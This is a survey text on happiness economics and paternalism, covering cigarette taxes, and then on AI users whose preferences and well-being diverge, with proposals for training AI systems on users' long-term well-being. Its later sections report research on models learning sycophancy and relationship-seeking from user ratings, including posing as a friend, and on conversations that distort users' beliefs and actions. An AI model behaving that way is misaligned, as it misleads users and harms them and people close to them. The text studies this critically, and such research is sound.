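Stutzer's other objection is that people care about how a decision is made as well as what it is. In a study published in 2010, the American economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned Indonesian villages to choose local projects by direct vote or at meetings of representatives. Villagers who voted were much more satisfied, although the projects were not very different. Researchers can detect this benefit in happiness data, but only if they compare ways of deciding. An official who estimates a project's effect and then imposes the project will leave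 the benefit out.

### The charge of technocracy

Singh and Alexandrova, in *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020), reject three assumptions that they find in the work of Paul Frijters and other happiness economists:

- that governments should base policy on facts about the net effect of something on happiness
- that well-being policy should be technocratic and centralised
- that only people who don't value happiness have credible objections.

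If a hypothetical regulation raises the satisfaction of 99 people by 0.2 points each and lowers one person's by 5, total satisfaction rises by 14.8 points. That total doesn't show whether anyone may impose the loss on the one person. Someone who values happiness highly could still object, which is a good reason to reject the third assumption. Singh and Alexandrova want well-being policy to be pluralistic, to fit its context and to involve the people it affects.

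Part of this charge applies equally to ordinary economic policy. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2023), in *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, argue that most proposals for well-being policy adopt the same "social planner perspective" as conventional economics. In a cost-benefit analysis, experts also add up gains and losses on other people's behalf, but they measure them in pounds rather than points on a well-being scale.

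### The case for well-being as the aim of government

Frijters, Clark, Layard and colleagues (2019) reply in *A Happy Choice* that judging policy by life satisfaction gives citizens more authority than the alternatives do. Ministries already pursue goals that officials chose, such as exam results, physical health and police numbers, whereas each person sets the standard for their own satisfaction score. Governments also have to trade one goal against another, so they need an overall standard, and *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) argues that the well-being of the population is the most reasonable one. It adds that well-being affects a government's chances of re-election more than anything else does.

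Frijters and colleagues admit that people can lie about their satisfaction and that survey designers can manipulate the answers. They compare the satisfaction measure to the QALY, which began as a crude average of survey answers about imagined illnesses and improved as people challenged it over two or three decades. They respond to the concern about centralisation by offering the British Empire's network of botanical gardens as a model. Local farmers experimented with new plants, and Kew Gardens in London collected and passed on what worked. Councils, firms and schools could do the same with ways of raising well-being.

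That is a fair answer to the charge of centralisation, and most of the policies Frijters and colleagues favour, such as mental health care and relationship coaching, offer people something they can refuse. It is a weaker defence of bans. When Ruth rates her life a 7, she isn't voting for a law against houses like hers. Frijters and colleagues say that citizens should agree, to a reasonable extent, that their government exists for their combined well-being, and that the government should then judge policies by their results. Sugden would say that this broad agreement doesn't cover each restriction that follows from it. This seems to be their main disagreement, and better surveys wouldn't settle it.

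Evidence about elections doesn't settle the objection that happiness-based policy overrides people's choices, because voters may reward a government for better times and still resent a particular ban. If rising happiness scores help governments stay in power, governments will also be more tempted to manipulate the scores.

### Which preferences a government counts

Haybron and Alexandrova argue in their 2013 chapter *Paternalism in Economics* that policy based on preferences can be paternalistic too, though defenders of choice often assume it can't be because it gives people what they want. People have far more preferences than an economist can use, so someone must decide which ones count. Suppose a ministry values a bypass by the time it will save drivers, because it can estimate from wages and fares what drivers would pay to save time. The residents may care more that the town stays a place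 where people know each other, but there is no market data on that. By counting only the drivers' time, the ministry has in effect decided what matters in the residents' lives. Someone must also judge which preferences to exclude because they rest on false beliefs or prejudice.

The argument shows that preference-based policy isn't neutral, but not that all policies are equally intrusive. Leaving some of the residents' preferences out of a road appraisal means not listening to them, whereas forbidding Ruth to buy a house stops her from acting on a preference that everyone can see.

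In *Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?* (2015), Haybron and the American philosopher Valerie Tiberius argue that both kinds of policy should promote well-being by the standards of the people the government serves, whatever the correct philosophical theory is. An official who is sure that hedonism is true shouldn't run a health service on that basis if patients care about more than pleasure. The official acts on other people's behalf, much as a lawyer acts for a client.

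Their standard is what people value, which may differ from what they choose on a given day. Ruth's lower score is therefore evidence against the house only to the extent that she values happiness. A policy that made her happier by keeping her in the flat would fail this standard if she cared more about the garden than about being happier. The preference-weighted indices of Benjamin and his co-authors are one way to estimate well-being by this standard for a population.

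This proposal is the most attractive because it explains why a happiness report can sometimes count against a choice without making happiness everyone's goal. But hardship can shape people's values, as with the woman who has stopped wanting a job. People's values also conflict, so a single law on smoking or housing can't follow all of them.

### Cigarette taxes and the happiness of likely smokers

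Smoking is a good test because smokers often say they want to stop. Their behaviour doesn't show whether a cigarette tax helps them. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier*, start from two theories that both predict people will smoke less when the price rises.

In the theory of rational addiction, smokers weigh today's pleasure against later harm consistently, discounting a harm k periods away to δᵏ of its full size, where δ is slightly below 1. A tax can only make such smokers worse off, since they could already have cut down if they had thought it worthwhile. In the rival theory, smokers discount the same harm to βδᵏ, where β is also below 1. This gives everything in the future less weight relative to the present, so they plan to quit next week but still smoke when next week comes.

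The invented numbers below set δ at 1 to keep the sums simple. Carla is consistent and Dan is not.

| | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of a cigarette now | 10 | 10 |
| Harm later | 8 | 15 |
| Weight on later harm when tempted (β) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value when tempted, no tax | 10 − 8 = 2, so she smokes | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so he smokes |
| Value when tempted, with a tax that costs 3 | −1, so she doesn't | −0.5, so he doesn't |
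| Effect of the tax, counting harm in full | Loses 2 | Gains 5 |

Carla and Dan make the same choices as each other, both with and without the tax, but the tax harms Carla and helps Dan. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore used happiness surveys to find out whether real smokers are more like Carla or Dan.

#### Design

The economists used 36,421 answers from a US national survey from 1973 to 1998 and 100,663 from a Canadian survey from 1985 to 1998. American states and Canadian provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times. A state that raises its tax may also be changing in other ways, so they compared people likely to smoke with people unlikely to smoke in the same state.

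They couldn't simply compare smokers with non-smokers. Someone who quit because of the tax would move from one group to the other, and most years of the surveys didn't ask about smoking. Instead they predicted each person's chance of smoking from age, sex, education, income, religious attendance and similar facts, and estimated

H = state effect + year effect + δT + θP + γ(T × P) + ζX.

H is 1 if the person gave the lowest happiness answer and 0 otherwise, T is the tax in dollars, P is the predicted chance of smoking, X is the personal facts, and δ is a coefficient. If a tax makes smokers less unhappy compared with other people, γ is negative.

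#### Results

The estimate of γ was −0.156 in the United States (standard error 0.045) and −0.048 in Canada (standard error 0.020). In the United States, an extra 10 cents of tax therefore went with a fall of about 1.6 percentage points in the chance that someone certain to smoke was "not too happy", relative to someone certain not to smoke. About 15 percent of American smokers gave that answer. The shares giving the two better answers both rose, though not by statistically significant amounts, so relabeling the answers wouldn't reverse the direction of the result.

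Several checks supported the result. Taxes on beer and petrol and general sales taxes didn't have the same effect, which counts against the idea that smokers were benefiting from what governments did with the money. In Canada the benefit was largest for single men, which makes it less likely that the benefit went to smokers' families. Another possible explanation is that rational smokers are happier years after a tax made them quit. The Canadian samples were large enough to compare one survey with the next, and unhappiness fell in the group most likely to smoke but not clearly in the group least likely to. The surveys were a year or more apart, so this doesn't fully rule out the rational theory.

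The size of the effect is hard to believe. By these estimates, a 50-cent tax would help an American smoker as much as moving from the poorest quarter of households to the richest, and cutting smoking by 60 percent would remove all unhappiness among smokers. Gruber and Mullainathan call the effects quite large but plausible given the harm smoking does. The calculation also scales up a small difference. Smokers had an average predicted chance of smoking of 0.46 and non-smokers 0.30, so a 50-cent tax would change the gap in unhappiness between two people with those chances by only about 1.2 points.

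Stutzer reports that he and Odermatt later used a similar approach in the European Union and found instead that life satisfaction fell when cigarette taxes rose. But smokers who wanted to quit were more satisfied under a comprehensive smoking ban. His explanation is that seeing other people smoke sets off cravings, which a ban can prevent and a higher price can't.

#### Whether the result justifies the tax

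The American and Canadian data are moderately good evidence that cigarette taxes did not make likely smokers less happy in those countries. Together with the European result, they are weak evidence that such taxes make smokers happier in general.

A fall in smokers' happiness after a cigarette tax wouldn't prove that the tax harms them. Gruber and Mullainathan point out that people who don't recognise their lack of self-control would feel worse off after a price rise even if it was good for them. So supporters can take a rise in happiness as proof that the tax works, and explain away a fall. A fair test would need to identify beforehand which smokers know they lack self-control.

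The best argument for the cigarette tax is that many smokers say they want to quit. Gruber and Mullainathan cite a survey in which eight out of ten American smokers said so. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent had quit by then. The tax helps people like these do something they already want to do, and happiness data can help check whether it succeeds. Sugden could reply that wanting to quit isn't the same as wanting to pay more. Smokers who want neither just lose money, and average happiness can rise even as they become worse off.

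Happiness data also didn't determine how high the tax should be. In related work, Gruber and Botond Kőszegi used estimates of the value of a life to put the harm that smokers do themselves at more than $35 a packet, and they derived a tax of well over $1 from that figure.

### When each side could accept an override

The two sides would demand different things of a law that restricts people for their own good:

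- Sugden could accept a restriction that the people it binds would agree to as being in their own interest. A majority's higher scores wouldn't replace that agreement.
- Economists who treat preferences as evidence of welfare would want to see a specific mistake, such as a false belief or a failure of self-control. They would also want signs that people endorse the restriction once they have lived with it.
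- Haybron and Tiberius would ask whether the choice defeats something the choosers themselves value.
- Nussbaum would ask whether the law protects an important capability or removes one, which makes compulsory schooling for children much easier to defend than restrictions on adults.
- Frey and Stutzer would want voters to have a real say and a statistics office that the government doesn't control.
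- Frijters, Layard and their co-authors would need a net gain in life satisfaction. The estimate should include how people feel about losing the option, and the gain should be greater than the government could get by informing people or offering them help for the same money.

A cigarette tax comes closer to meeting these conditions than most restrictions, since most smokers want to quit and the tax leaves cigarettes on sale. It would come closer still if smokers themselves voted for it. A ban on new houses at the edge of Ruth's city would fail most of the conditions if its purpose were to make buyers happier, because many people knowingly accept the drive in order to have a garden, and the ministry could instead tell the others what commuters report. The ministry might have other good reasons for the ban, such as traffic or lost farmland, but those concern harm to other people and don't depend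 on Ruth's 7.

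## Studies of AI users whose preferences and well-being diverge

Suppose Ruth had asked a chatbot about the house before she bought it and had been shown two answers to compare. In one, the chatbot praised her plan and described summer evenings in the garden. In the other, it asked how she would cope with two hours of traffic a day. If she had picked the first, a developer using RLHF would have trained the model to give more answers like it. Her pick would have been a choice, as her purchase was, but she would have made it within seconds, long before she could know whether the advice was good.

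An answer that praises a doubtful plan is an example of sycophancy, which is unjustified agreement or flattery by an AI system. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish it from sympathy. An answer can acknowledge that Ruth is tired of her flat without endorsing the purchase. It becomes sycophantic if it backs her view when the evidence is weak or the plan could do harm. The researchers argue that training on quick comparisons predictably produces sycophancy, since people tend to score agreement highly.

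### What people reward when they compare answers

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what models learn from people's ratings. They used ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries had given to language models' answers in 2023 to fine-tune (train further) a small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1. One version learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another also adapted to each person's own ratings.

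In 2025, 530 of the original participants returned and talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The models were the two fine-tuned versions, the original Llama, and a Llama model given a written description of the participant. The conversations covered four subjects, including the participant's own emotional well-being. Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a week's subscription, up to $10.

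| Model | Share who preferred its opening answer | Rating compared with the original | Weekly price compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, adapted to each person | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | | |
| Written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

The prices were hypothetical, but they ranked the models in the same order as the choices and ratings did. People preferred the fine-tuned models on every stated measure, and by at least as much when they talked about their emotions.

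The researchers then had another AI model score the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which includes posing as a friend and claiming shared experiences. They also scored 0.46 higher for specificity, meaning concrete advice that fits the person. All three traits were associated with higher ratings, even after the researchers accounted for answer length.

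| Trait | Effect of fine-tuning on the trait | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' higher ratings, since nobody assigned the traits at random. Specificity, which probably does help users, contributed about twice as much as sycophancy. But one extra point of sycophancy made up for losing about 0.46 points of specificity (2.25 / 4.88), so a developer who trains only on ratings will sometimes give up useful detail for flattery.

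Kirk and colleagues think the long-term consequences of sycophancy and relationship-seeking could be serious. The whole experiment took participants an average of 52 minutes, so it can't test this.

### What flattery and advice do to users

According to Anderson and colleagues' summary of 2026 findings by Myra Cheng and co-authors, sycophantic models made people less willing to do things for others and more dependent on the system. Together with the ratings in *PRISM-X*, this is the clearest sign of a gap between what users reward and what does good, because sycophancy also raises a model's score.

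It is less clear that the users themselves are worse off. Suppose Ruth quarrels with her sister and asks a chatbot who was in the right. If it takes her side, she may like the answer and put off apologising. Some of the harm falls on her sister, who never rates the answer. Ruth is harmed too if she values the friendship, but she may not notice for months. People who say they don't intend to apologise may also do so later. Dependence on an assistant isn't clearly harmful either, since people depend on many tools that make their lives better. It counts against an assistant mainly if it replaces something the user would miss, such as a skill or a friend.

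Lennart Luettgau and co-authors found in 2025 that people readily followed personal advice from AI assistants, but that their well-being did not improve as a result. Following advice takes more effort than clicking on a preferred answer, so it is stronger evidence of what people want. The lack of improvement suggests that even this kind of choice can be a poor guide to how people will feel.

The result counts against claims that personal advice from AI makes people happier, but it doesn't show that following the advice was a mistake. Someone who asks how to word a job application may want the job for her children's sake, and a better letter would serve that goal without changing her mood. The gain may also be too small for standard well-being questions to detect, as the Treasury warns.

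Lujain Ibrahim and other researchers reported in 2026 that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. According to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Ibrahim's team found little evidence of changes in users' wider psychological well-being. The harms of sycophancy may therefore appear in people's relationships before they appear in their moods, if they ever do.

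### Two weeks without AI assistants

The deactivation experiment tested whether people would be better off without any AI assistant, a question that none of the experiments on sycophancy answers. It ran between May and July 2026 with 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Participants rated their loneliness, mood and social lives in repeated surveys and answered short daily questions.

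Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey.

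These effects are surprising because few participants used ChatGPT for company. About 84 percent said they used it most often for productivity. The likely explanation is that people lose conversations when they ask an assistant things they would otherwise have asked a colleague or relative. Some participants described asking their family for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7 percent of the written answers from the 14-day group mentioned turning to people for help, and 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives.

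The evidence for a small effect on loneliness is decent but not strong. Both differences only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26 percent of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded the participants' compensation through a grant but had no say in the design or analysis.

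Going without AI had no statistically significant effect on mood or wider psychological well-being. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because the researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations and could have missed smaller ones. At the later survey, the estimated effects were 0.08 standard deviations for mood and 0.07 for wider well-being. These are close to the 0.09 gain that Allcott and colleagues found among people who left Facebook, but they could easily be due to chance.

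#### What the payment shows about preferences

The experiment accepted only people who were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so no participant valued a week of access at more than $40. It did not measure what users would pay to keep their assistants, or show whether a typical participant would have stopped for $35 or $5. It also excluded everyone who would have wanted more than $40, who are probably the people who value AI most.

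In the Facebook experiment, people who spent a month away asked for less money to stay off longer. The nearest equivalent here is how much people used AI afterwards. Participants in the 14-day group reported spending less time on it than the others did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their usage records, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. We therefore can't tell whether two weeks away changed how much people wanted an assistant or only what they reported.

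### Conversations that users like at the time

To study ordinary use outside experiments, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Its researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as an interaction that makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. This is close to Haybron and Tiberius's standard for public policy because both use the person's own values to assess the outcome.

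A conversation can't show what happened in someone's life, so the researchers measured only the potential for disempowerment. They had one of the company's own models, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each conversation from "none" to "severe", and checked its ratings against human ones. An answer that confirms a user's self-diagnosis without caveat would count as severe potential for distorting beliefs. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorting value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorting actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

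The researchers ran the same analysis on conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. But ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted value judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to their values. For example, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition".

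We would expect this if users were mistaken about their own interests. They liked the answer, acted on it and regretted the result. But the ratings probably overstate the pattern. Someone who sends a drafted message and is pleased with how it went has less reason to come back and mention it, so the cases the researchers could identify are likely to include too many regrets. People who give a thumbs up or down also aren't typical users, and the analysis compares different conversations rather than one person's ratings before and after acting.

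However, users who came to believe something false and seemed to act on it, sometimes by ending a relationship, kept rating their conversations favourably. Neither their ratings nor their later happiness reports are likely to reveal the harm; like Kagan's deceived businessman, they would give good scores because of the false belief. Only outside evidence, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a relative's account, could correct the error.

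### How much people use AI and how they are doing

Since ratings can miss harm, Anthropic also asked users about their lives. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, 624 of whom answered again in September. According to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), about 70 percent said their lives were going well or very well, a share similar to that in surveys of the general public. The researchers also asked about users' relationships, self-knowledge and confidence in their abilities.

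The amount of use had almost no relation to any of these. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* adds that this held whether use was measured in active minutes, days or conversations, and that even the heaviest 1 percent of users showed no sign of lower well-being. People who said they used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use reported better lives, and people who felt resigned to it reported worse ones.

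Anthropic was studying its own product, and Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists several other reasons for caution. The study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, and the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. The participants were paid volunteers, with heavy users and paying customers over-represented. Only 28 percent answered the second survey, and people who had cut back on Claude were more likely to drop out. If some of them had cut back because Claude was making their lives worse, the second survey would have underrepresented the people it harmed.

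A correlation near zero also doesn't show that using AI has no effect. Let W be a person's well-being and T the time they spend with the assistant, and suppose that W = a + bT + u, where b is the true effect of an extra hour a day and u is everything else in their life. Comparing heavy users with light users gives

observed slope = b + Cov(T, u) / Var(T).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using AI for an extra hour a day lowers well-being by 0.1 points, but people who use it for an hour more tend to have more interesting jobs, which raise their well-being by 0.1. The observed slope of well-being against hours of use is then −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. A benefit from AI could be hidden in the same way if unhappy people use it more. Anthropic acknowledges that its study can't separate these possibilities.

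The link with deliberate use has the same weakness. Someone who feels in control of her life will probably feel better, as in Killingsworth's data, and will probably also say that she controls her use of AI.

#### Scores for people's own abilities

Between the two surveys, the average score for confidence in one's abilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the drop, and many young people start a course or a job in September.

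HuffPost Greece reports that a quarter of this age group said one of their skills had worsened since they started using AI, compared with 7 percent of people aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported a lost skill did not rate their abilities lower than others did. The researchers suggest that many now count what they can do with AI among their own abilities. If so, AI has changed their reporting function, and their ratings could stay steady while their skills decline. Whether that loss matters depends on whether they will always have access to AI.

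#### A trial that varied the kind of use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already run a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, described in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The trial varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended.

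Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence on the chatbot. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. The voice modes were associated with better well-being when people used them briefly and worse well-being when they used them for long periods every day. The more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text, which suggests that features people find appealing don't necessarily harm them.

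Participants who talked longer each day also had worse outcomes, which seems to contradict the Claude survey. But they chose how long to talk, so lonely participants may have talked more. The researchers say the link isn't causal and warn against generalising from the results, which they published before peer review.

In a parallel study, OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional engagement was rare. Even among the heaviest voice mode users, it was common only in a small group, who were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. An average across all users could therefore look reassuring even if this group were doing badly.

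### Why the studies give different pictures

| Study | Comparison | Main outcomes | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Fine-tuned models with others | Choices, ratings, hypothetical prices | Under an hour |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | 14 days without AI with one day | Loneliness, mood, social contact | Two weeks, plus a survey two weeks later |
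| Anthropic's conversation analysis | Conversations with and without potential for disempowerment | Thumbs up or down | Single conversations |
| Anthropic's survey | Heavier with lighter users | Life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge, abilities | Six months |
| OpenAI and MIT trial | Voice with text, and kinds of conversation | Loneliness, dependence, social contact | Four weeks |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. *PRISM-X* compares one model with another, while the deactivation experiment compares having an assistant with not having one. A less flattering assistant could be better for people than a flattering one and still leave them slightly lonelier than they would be with no assistant. The Claude survey can't test either claim, because everyone in it used the same company's models and nobody assigned them to use those models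 more or less.

The studies' different outcome measures could also explain why the deactivation experiment found a difference in loneliness while the Claude survey found nothing. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, spending a day alone was linked far more weakly to people's ratings of their lives on the ladder than to their feelings. A small loss of company might therefore hardly affect answers about life as a whole, even over six months.

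The models also change quickly. HuffPost Greece reports that in the Claude study, Claude gave flattering answers in 8 percent of women's conversations and 2.6 percent of men's in the spring, but in 1 percent and 0.5 percent by September. A 2025 experiment on sycophancy may therefore overstate the risk in newer models, at least in Claude. However, a developer that keeps training for high ratings will have a reason to let the risk grow again.

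None of the studies in the table measured both what people would pay to keep an assistant and how their lives went with and without it, as the Facebook experiment did for Facebook. Without both measures, we can't say how far people's preferences for AI depart from their well-being, or in how many cases. The deactivation experiment comes closest, but it would need to record each person's price before and after the two weeks. It would also need to measure what people lose without the assistant, since someone might reasonably accept slightly more loneliness in return for finishing work on time. The experiment recorded how long people worked and on what kinds of task, but not how much they got done.

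None of these studies randomly assigned people to a flattering or a candid assistant for several months and then let them choose which to keep. If people who had used both chose the candid one, their earlier ratings would look like a mistake. If they kept choosing the flattering one even though they knew it had made them lonelier, researchers would still have to ask why, since they might have another goal or be acting out of habit.

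These studies also leave out effects on other people. The deactivation experiment removed assistants from a few hundred people whose friends and colleagues mostly kept theirs. Participants could ask those people for help, but had little reason to be asked in return. If a whole workplace stopped using AI, the gain in companionship might be larger, or it might be smaller if people got tired of answering questions. None of these studies asked AI users what they would pay for everyone around them to stop as well, as Bursztyn and his colleagues asked students about social media.

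## Proposals to train AI systems on users' well-being

A developer who finds that quick comparisons reward flattery could penalise flattery and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Several researchers want a bigger change because they think preferences are the wrong target when people ask an AI system for help with their lives. They disagree about what should replace preferences, and a user's later report of how she is doing is one candidate among others.

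### Why preferences make a poor target

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He sees three problems with revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how others live, and some of these preferences are malicious. And people who have had few opportunities may want less than they deserve, as when a woman stops wanting a job.

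Following informed preferences would avoid many mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself or somebody else. Gabriel therefore considers having AI serve people's interests, such as health, security, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth. People disagree less about these than about which goals are rational, and a system that served them wouldn't help anyone harm herself. But he finds this target incomplete, because stealing might be in someone's interest without being right, and a system would also need a way to weigh one person's claims against another's. He favours moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

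Gabriel defines a person's interests as what is good for them "objectively speaking", so even on the interest-based view a happiness score would be one piece of evidence among several.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions, rather than report what they want for themselves. Such judgements are enough for a shopping list or a homework problem, but a model trained to predict them gives little evidence of which answers would benefit someone over a year.

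Preferences also change, and not only because people learn more. Suppose Ruth takes up gardening to become someone who enjoys it. Her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, so an assistant can't choose between them by asking which she would hold if she knew more. If it aims only to satisfy whatever she wants at the time, it may succeed more often by shifting her towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

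Tan and colleagues would instead train an assistant to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected should agree on. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants and recognises that some options can't be ranked. It helps someone make informed choices without trying to "optimize that person's life", and it may refuse to help them harm others.

An assistant trained on the standards of a good adviser would ask Ruth about the traffic because good advisers raise such things, while one trained on users' well-being would ask only if asking tended to go with better reports later. Standards are easier to apply, since a rater can check an answer against them immediately. But experts can be wrong about what good advice does for people, and later reports could help identify standards that don't work.

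### An opt-in mode and "positive alignment"

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on. Companies would keep their usual training for coding, summaries and other work that people can judge at once. The researchers compare the new mode to a mentor or therapist, whom people trust partly for telling them things they don't want to hear.

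Users would also pick the assistant's role. The last column of the table applies the three roles to Ruth's house.

| Role | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Carries out the request | Drafts her offer to the seller |
| Collaborator | Thinks the problem through with her | Works out the costs of both homes with her |
| Coach | Challenges her when it matters | Asks how she will cope with two hours of traffic a day |

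Anderson and colleagues want the mode to take account of other people, such as the sister Ruth quarrelled with, who never rates the answers. They would add limits to the training, because training only on each user's well-being would ignore harm to others.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make the broader proposal that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, which they take to include health, meaning, character and close relationships as well as satisfaction. They think AI researchers have concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychologists once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can pass every safety test and still flatter people. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the paper doesn't commit those companies to anything.

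Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of objective goods, and the exercise of human abilities as the account of a good life. Many people could accept their proposal for that reason, but it omits the weights a developer would most need to train a model, such as how much a gain in meaning counts against a loss of comfort. They would leave such decisions to users and communities. Preference-weighted indices like those of Benjamin and colleagues could supply some of the weights, with the faults those indices already have.

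### A possible training loop

To train on well-being, a developer would have to choose an outcome, decide when to measure it, work out which responses contributed to it, and fit a reward model to the results.

#### Choosing the outcome

Anderson and colleagues suggest comparing whole systems using established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would add questions about the particular decision or habit at stake, for example whether users regret what they did or have made progress towards a goal.

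A single conversation will rarely change how satisfied someone is with her whole life, which is why the Treasury warns against using life satisfaction to value small benefits. Answers to a question about the decision itself should change more, but they measure less of what matters. Ruth could have no regrets about the house and still be more tired and lonely than before.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measures that are quicker to collect, such as whether a user feels more in control, more capable and closer to other people soon after a conversation. They also suggest checking whether someone who got help can do the task alone the next time. These measures would be useful for training only if they predict how people are doing months later, and developers would have to check that for each measure.

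#### Deciding when to ask

Anderson and colleagues suggest following up with users days or weeks later. The best delay probably depends on the subject. In Levitt's coin-toss study, people who had made a major change were clearly happier after six months but not after two. A developer who asked at two months would have had little reason to reward advice to leave a bad job. Longer delays also have drawbacks, since more will have happened in the user's life and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

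Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form a preference when asked about it, so the wording or order of questions changes what they say they want. A user who expects a monthly survey about regret might also start to look for regrets.

#### Crediting earlier responses

In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges a single response. A user's report on their well-being six months later might follow hundreds of responses, and the developer has to work out which of them helped. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romance. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but over several weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and a rater judging one answer at a time would not see this.

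One remedy is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. If V(c) is the prediction after conversation c, the credit for response t is

V(c after response t) − V(c before response t).

Suppose the outcome is Ruth's rating, six months later, of how good her decision was, from 0 to 10. The predictions in this table are invented.

| Point in time | Predicted or actual answer | Credit |
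|---|---|---|
| Ruth describes the house | 6.0 | |
| The assistant asks about the traffic | 6.8 | +0.8 |
| The assistant praises the garden | 6.5 | −0.3 |
| The assistant suggests trying the drive on a wet Tuesday | 7.1 | +0.6 |
| Ruth answers the survey | 7.0 | −0.1 |
| Total | | +1.0 |

The credits add up to her actual answer minus the prediction made before the assistant had done anything. The assistant couldn't affect that starting prediction, so the total rewards the same behaviour as the survey answer would, but the credits arrive sooner and in smaller pieces. This holds even if the value model's predictions along the way are poor, as long as the developer includes the last row. If the developer skips the survey to save money and trains on predictions alone, poor predictions can reward the wrong behaviour.

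Anderson and colleagues stress that the method doesn't help choose the outcome. It distributes credit for whatever the survey measures, even when the survey measures it badly.

The value model also has to learn from a fair comparison. If careful buyers are the ones who bring up traffic themselves, conversations about traffic will precede good outcomes whether or not they help. The developer could avoid this by having the assistant bring up traffic with a randomly chosen half of users.

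#### Fitting the reward model

The developer could then compare whole conversations by how they turned out. Anderson and colleagues call this the most expensive kind of signal, because someone has to collect the outcomes over time. A reward model would give conversation A a score R(A), chosen so that the chance of A having the better outcome is

P = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

RLHF often applies this formula to single responses, and the model of the medical students' rankings has the same form. If two options' scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring one has a 55 percent chance of being preferred.

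The later version is harder for two reasons. A rater can read two answers to the same question, but Ruth can live through only one series of conversations, so the developer must compare her with someone else, who has a different life and may use the scale differently. The comparisons are also very noisy. Suppose one assistant raises later well-being by 0.1 standard deviations more than another. In about 47 percent of comparisons, the person who used the worse assistant would still report the higher score.

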